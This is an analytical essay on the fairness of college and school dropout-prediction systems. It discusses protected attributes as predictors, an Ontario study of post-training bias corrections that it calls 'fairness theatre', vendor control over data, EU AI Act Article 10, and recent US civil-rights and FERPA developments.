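In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested how much including these attributes matters at a large American public university. Using records of 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 in online degree programmes, they predicted who would not return the following autumn, with and without four attributes: gender, under-represented minority status, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need. They tested the models on the students who entered in 2018.

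| | With the four facts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| On campus: miss rate | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| On campus: false-alarm rate | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| Online: miss rate | 32.7% | 32.9% |
| Online: false-alarm rate | 17.6% | 17.7% |

Neither these differences nor the changes in the gaps between groups were statistically significant. The simplest explanation is that the four facts were very poor predictors of who left this university, even when used alone. The other predictors, such as first-term grades, also revealed little about race or income, although they partly revealed gender.

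Including the four facts slightly changed the order of students on the risk list. On campus, first-generation students moved down by an average of 62 places out of 14,275, and other students moved up by 27. Yu and colleagues consider this a small gain in fairness, because the group that left more often now looked less risky, and they conclude that including the facts is preferable. Their view fits the stigma argument, but if advisers work down the list, they will reach first-generation students later.

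In Virginia's course model, adding race had the opposite effect and raised Black students' risk scores. The effect of including race depends on what the other predictors already capture, so nobody can tell in advance whether it will raise or lower a group's scores.

Newer evidence supports part of each position. Cheng and colleagues found that removing sensitive facts may not end bias, because a model can learn the same patterns from related predictors. They also found that adding records of students' work on practice assignments made the models depend less on demographic facts. With records up to the first unit review, the models could identify at-risk students while treating the groups about equally, though again in a sample of 215.

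Including race as a predictor makes most sense when flagged students get help and the school has checked its outcome records against an independent source. If the records haven't been checked, a model that uses race can learn any racial bias in instructors' marks and repeat it. The school should keep race on file even if the model doesn't use it, because without it nobody can calculate error rates for each racial group or discover that the model is unfair.

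### What better records ask of students

Adding new predictors could fix problems that reweighting can't. Brookings mentions campus climate and family support, which may matter particularly to minority students but which colleges often don't record. To use them, a college would have to ask students how welcome they feel and whether anyone at home can help them.

Some students will not want to answer, and refusals may be more common in some groups than in others. In Michigan, Black students replied far less often than White students to a request about using their data. If 80% of A's students answered a question about family support but only 50% of B's did, the new predictor would improve predictions more for A, and the analyst would have another missing value to fill in for half of B's students.

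The answers would also have to stay on file for years. A district that first asked its ninth graders in autumn 2026 could not train a model of on-time graduation on their answers until 2030. Those students would have given up their privacy but left school before their answers could improve anyone's score. Meanwhile, staff could read the answers or a thief could steal them, and exposing a parent's drinking does more harm than exposing an algebra grade. Replacing demographic facts with records of students' work also intrudes on their privacy, because it means watching what they do more closely.

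Checking the data for a fault takes far less information than adding a new predictor, which requires an answer from every student who gets a score. The district could trace a random 100 of B's 280 recorded dropouts to estimate how many had finished school elsewhere. If 29% of the sample had, the true share would probably be within about 7 points of that, provided the district could trace nearly everyone in the sample. It could then delete its tracing notes and keep only the corrected labels. Directing help to whole schools, as researchers proposed in Wisconsin, would require no new facts about individual students.

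A request for an old transcript is easier to justify than a survey about home life, because Ruth's new teachers would use her old marks anyway and she would not have to reveal anything new.

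## Who can change the data: vendors, schools and the law

Ruth's district can ask her old school for her marks, but if it bought its early-warning system from a vendor, it may not be able to make the model use them. The vendor usually chose the outcome to predict, the predictors and the training records. The district sees only the scores, but it is accountable to parents for how staff use them.

### What a college buys

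*Fairness Theatre*, the Ontario study by Kelly McConvey and three colleagues, describes two kinds of purchase. Some colleges buy a finished product that produces scores without any work by their own analysts. Others buy an automated machine-learning platform, which chooses a model and fits it to their records.

In earlier fieldwork, the Ontario college's data scientists said they could see little of how their platform worked and could not adjust the algorithm it picked. They could improve the model only by adding data. Building a system in-house takes skilled staff, and the public share of Ontario colleges' funding had fallen from 54% to 32% in a decade.

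The outcome in the study's data was the college's own definition of success, although the study's diagram of this arrangement shows the vendor controlling the outcome. A college with a platform like this one can therefore probably change its label without the vendor's consent, but a college that buys a finished product may not be able to.

### The Ontario records

The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a replica from 168,550 records of students entering their first semester. Like the vendor's model, the replica combined many decision trees, and it used 46 predictors. They trained it on half of the records, used a quarter to adjust the scores and tested it on the remaining 42,138. They then treated the replica as if they could not alter it, and changed only its predictions.

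Changing the predictions could not fix the label, which defines success as completing a programme in the time allowed. Everyone else is labelled unsuccessful, whether they failed their courses, ran out of money or transferred elsewhere. If the system flags a student who then moves to a university and graduates, the flag counts as correct.

Only 47% of students had a first-generation status on file, leaving about 89,000 blanks. The replica used the field as a predictor because the college's system did, but the researchers considered it too incomplete for comparing error rates, so they could not check whether the model treated first-generation students fairly. The data they analysed had no field for race or disability.

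Another 154 students had "unknown" gender, a category that combines non-binary students, those who preferred not to say and those with no gender on record. The test data included 42 of them, and the published rates imply that 18 succeeded. The replica wrongly flagged 6 of those 18, a false-alarm rate of 33%, compared with 3% for women and 7% for men. With so few students, the true rate could be from about 12% to 57%.

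### Six corrections to the predictions

The researchers adapted six published methods for correcting a model after training:

- GetFair searches for a single new cut-off for everyone.
- Decoupled classifiers convert the scores into new ones, using a separate formula for each group.
- Reject option changes predictions for students whose estimated chance of success is between 40% and 60%. It predicts success for those in the group it considers disadvantaged and failure for the others.
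- Modification with bias scores (MBS) reverses predictions that seem to depend most on group membership, until the gap between groups is below a set limit.
- Bias mitigation trains a second model to estimate how a student's prediction would change if the student belonged to another group. It then changes some predictions in the group it considers disadvantaged.
- Group-balanced conformal prediction (GBCP) gives each group its own cut-off, so that the system predicts success for about half of each group.

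The table shows the results for domestic and international students, with the study's error rates converted because it counts predicted success as "positive".

| Correction | Flagged, domestic / international | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% / 8% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 56% |
| GetFair | 21% / 8% | 5% / 2% | 50% / 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24% / 8% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 56% |
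| Reject option | 29% / 8% | 12% / 2% | 38% / 58% |
| MBS | 24% / 9% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 55% |
| Bias mitigation | 24% / 4% | 8% / 1% | 44% / 77% |
| GBCP | 53% / 56% | 37% / 50% | 16% / 9% |

The scores in the first row had already been adjusted once to match actual success rates. Before that adjustment, the system missed 37% of unsuccessful domestic students and 41% of unsuccessful international students. The study says the adjustment widened this gap slightly, but its tables show an increase from 4 points to 12.5.

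Decoupled classifiers changed none of these predictions, and MBS changed only 76. GBCP nearly equalised the share of each group that the system flagged. But it did so by flagging more than half of all students, and the college's advisers could handle only between 8% and 25%. GBCP also missed the fewest unsuccessful students, though a college with enough advisers for that many students could get a similar result without GBCP by flagging more people.

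MBS changed far more predictions when the researchers applied it to gender, reversing 4,842. False alarms almost disappeared for everyone, so the gap in false-alarm rates did too. But the miss rate rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men. Judging by the published rates, nearly 3,400 students who did not complete their programmes lost their flags. The gap between women and men was already under the method's 5-point limit, so the few students of unknown gender probably triggered the whole change.

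The researchers call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the measure on a college's dashboard improves while students are no better off.

### Why two corrections favoured the wrong group

Reject option and bias mitigation both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. That group was international students, who made up 42% of the records. The replica already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students, and both methods widened that gap.

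Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The published rates imply that about 570 of those students did not complete their programmes. Someone who accepts the stigma argument would object that the method removed flags from the group that already had the fewest false alarms. Under the support argument, the method harmed the group it was meant to help, because struggling international students became much less likely to get a call.

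When the researchers set both methods to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate instead, reject option worked as intended. The gap in predicted success fell from 16 points to 9, and the miss rates moved close together, at 50% for domestic students and 46% for international ones. As a result, more of the struggling domestic students went unflagged. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because its other settings worked only for a minority.

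The study's claim that procurement leaves colleges unable to detect or override such mistakes seems too strong. The researchers' own versions of the methods included the group-size rule, and they found the problem using predictions, group labels and outcomes, which a college would also have. The results are better evidence against automatic corrections than against buying a system.

Nobody tested the vendor's own model, and the researchers had no flag or error rates from it to compare with the replica's. They do not expect their exact figures to apply elsewhere. But changing predictions moves errors between students without adding any information about them, regardless of how closely the replica matches the vendor's model.

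### What European law asks of training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act directly regulates the training data of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It binds the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. Its requirements correspond fairly well to the faults in student records.

| Fault | What Article 10 requires |
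|---|---|
| Coverage gap | Data that sufficiently represent the people and the setting the system is for |
| Poor choice of outcome | A statement of what the data are supposed to measure |
| Label error | Data that are as complete and free of errors as possible |
| Differential measurement error | A search for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and steps to reduce them |
| Earlier help | Particular attention to bias when a system's outputs influence its later inputs |

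The second requirement is weak because Article 10 does not explicitly require evidence that a vendor's assumptions are true. A vendor that writes "late graduation measures need for help" has stated its assumption, even if it offers no evidence. The Act also sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" representative data. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly so that companies would have the standards first.

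It is unclear whether predicting dropout counts as high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists four uses in education: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes (including when the results are used to steer a student's learning), assessing what level of education someone should get, and detecting cheating in tests. Predicting dropout is not on the list. A vendor could argue that predicting whether a student will leave does not evaluate what the student has learned. That argument is weaker for a model like Virginia's, which predicts course grades, and weaker still if a school uses the scores to place students in courses.

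Some systems on the list can avoid the high-risk duties by showing that they pose little risk, but this exception does not cover systems that profile people. An early-warning system almost certainly profiles students, since it uses personal data to predict how each student will behave or perform.

The duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the law moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 10, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

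A school that only uses a vendor's system has the narrower duty of making sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. But a European college that trained its own model on a purchased platform, as the Ontario college did, would probably count as the provider and have to meet Article 10 itself. Orrick adds that the Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. This could help a college compare error rates by ethnicity.

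### What remains of federal law in the United States

American federal civil-rights law has no equivalent of Article 10. It can affect the data only indirectly, when a school's use of a system discriminates. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes, and Title IX prohibits sex discrimination in education. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act prohibit disability discrimination, and all four provisions remain in force.

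The Education Department has withdrawn guidance on how such laws apply to AI. Klein (2026), in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, reported on 3 December that the department had scrapped more than 100 documents, including one on AI bias. Knott (2026), in *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*, puts the total at 118 and quotes the education secretary as writing that the department will no longer rely on them as statements of its policy. Modan (2026), in *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*, reports that the department said it wanted to curb "federal micromanagement" and that one expert predicted confusion for schools.

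The U.S. Department of Education's main document on the subject was *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2024. K-12 Dive described it on its release as the civil rights office's first resource on AI, with 21 examples of possible discrimination. The department's copy now carries an undated notice of rescission.

The guidance gave two examples where a complaint would probably justify an investigation. In the first, a high school buys early-warning software that predicts dropout from attendance, discipline, family structure and membership of a racial or ethnic minority. The software puts red flags beside students' names on class rosters, and an assistant principal excludes those students from college visits because he thinks the visits would be a waste of time. In the second, a school sets punishments using a risk score trained on its own biased discipline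 records. The principal defends the score by saying that the software isn't given students' race.

The guidance created no new law, so withdrawing it did not make either practice legal. A change that took effect on 24 July 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) probably matters more. The department removed from its Title VI rules the "disparate impact" standard, under which a policy can be discriminatory because of its effects, whatever its purpose. In *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI*, Mitropoulos and Hildonen (2026) write that the department will now act only on intentional discrimination, and they expect a legal challenge.

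The Education Department argued that the old disparate-impact standard had pushed schools into racial balancing for fear of federal enforcement. Sixty civil-rights and education groups replied that discrimination is not always explicit (ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)). The standard mattered for early-warning systems because a model can learn from unfairly recorded suspensions without anyone intending to discriminate. Private individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so the department had been the main enforcer.

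Both examples in the guidance relied on a different test, namely whether a school treated similar students differently because of race. Complaints like these could therefore still succeed, although the department may now be less willing to infer intent from a biased score.

The same test creates a legal risk for schools that try to correct a model. Adding race as a predictor narrowed the gap in Virginia's course model, and separate cut-offs by race could equalise error rates. Either change would treat students with otherwise identical records differently because of race, so the school could face a complaint of intentional discrimination. Tracing transfers or re-marking exams carries much less legal risk, because the school can apply the same procedure to everyone.

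### State law, parents and contracts

State law can go further than federal law. K-12 Dive reports that the National School Boards Association pointed out that the July change does not override state laws, state constitutions or local policies. Illinois civil-rights law, for example, lets people sue public bodies over practices with discriminatory effects by race or gender, even without proof of intent.

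Parents have a more direct way to change the data, because the federal student-privacy law FERPA lets them inspect their child's education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate ones. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college. A father could ask the school to remove an absence that belongs to another child, but he could not use FERPA to argue that a teacher marked an essay unfairly. Correcting a record also would not retrain a model already trained on it.

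Colleges can also set conditions in their contracts with vendors. McConvey and colleagues suggest requiring vendors to describe the students in the training data and explain their choice of predictors. They also propose regular audits, shared with student representatives, and a right to have the model retrained when circumstances change. The contract would set penalties for gaps between groups that exceed an agreed limit.

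If a contract limited only the gender gap in false-alarm rates, a vendor could comply by using MBS, and thousands of struggling students would no longer be flagged. The contract should at least also limit miss rates and set a minimum number of students the system has to flag.

### The argument over secrecy

Vendors often treat their algorithms and training data as trade secrets. They argue that if a model's weights were public, competitors could copy it and schools could manipulate scores. Manipulation is a real danger where scores bring in money, as in Nevada. Vendors also argue that a model trained on several colleges' records may contain information about students whom the buyer has no right to know about.

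Schools can answer that they use public money to make decisions about children and can't defend a score they don't understand. They also can't tell from scores alone whether the model is predicting the wrong thing.

Vendors have good reasons to hide model weights and individual student records, but much weaker reasons to hide how the label treats students who transfer, how many students from each group were in the training data, or how the model handles missing data. A competitor would gain little from those facts, and a school could hardly use them to manipulate a score. For anything more sensitive, an outside auditor could inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement.

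Even a right to inspect may achieve little. *Fairness Theatre* cites research showing that audits often fail because the systems are complex and vendors cooperate only partly, and that a single college has little bargaining power in a market with few sellers. Colleges could get better terms by buying together. Owning the system doesn't guarantee transparency either. Wisconsin's education department ran its own system and did not publish its analysis of the racial gap.

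### What a school can check with scores and outcomes

A school that has only the vendor's scores can still learn a good deal by matching them with its own records.

| Check | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| False-alarm and miss rates for each group | Which students bear the errors |
| Actual outcomes of students with similar scores in each group | Scores that are too high or too low for one group |
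| The same comparison for new and returning students | Harm from short histories |
| The same comparison for each year | A model that no longer fits the school's students |
| Number of flags against the number of places | A cut-off that staff can't act on |

Suppose 200 students in group A and 200 in group B had scores near 0.35, and 30% of those in A and 42% of those in B failed to graduate on time. The 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the scores probably understate B's risk relative to A's. The district could tell advisers to treat a score of 0.35 as about 0.42 for students in B. It would not need the vendor's permission unless the contract forbade the change, but if the groups were racial, it would face the legal risk described above. It could make a similar adjustment for new students more easily.

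These checks can't detect false outcome records, so the school would also have to trace a sample of leavers.

It can test the effect of missing marks by saving each new student's risk score before and after an old transcript arrives. If the scores are accurate, the transcripts should raise some and lower others, leaving the average about the same. If the average falls by 10 points, the model had been overestimating the risk of students like Ruth because their marks were missing.
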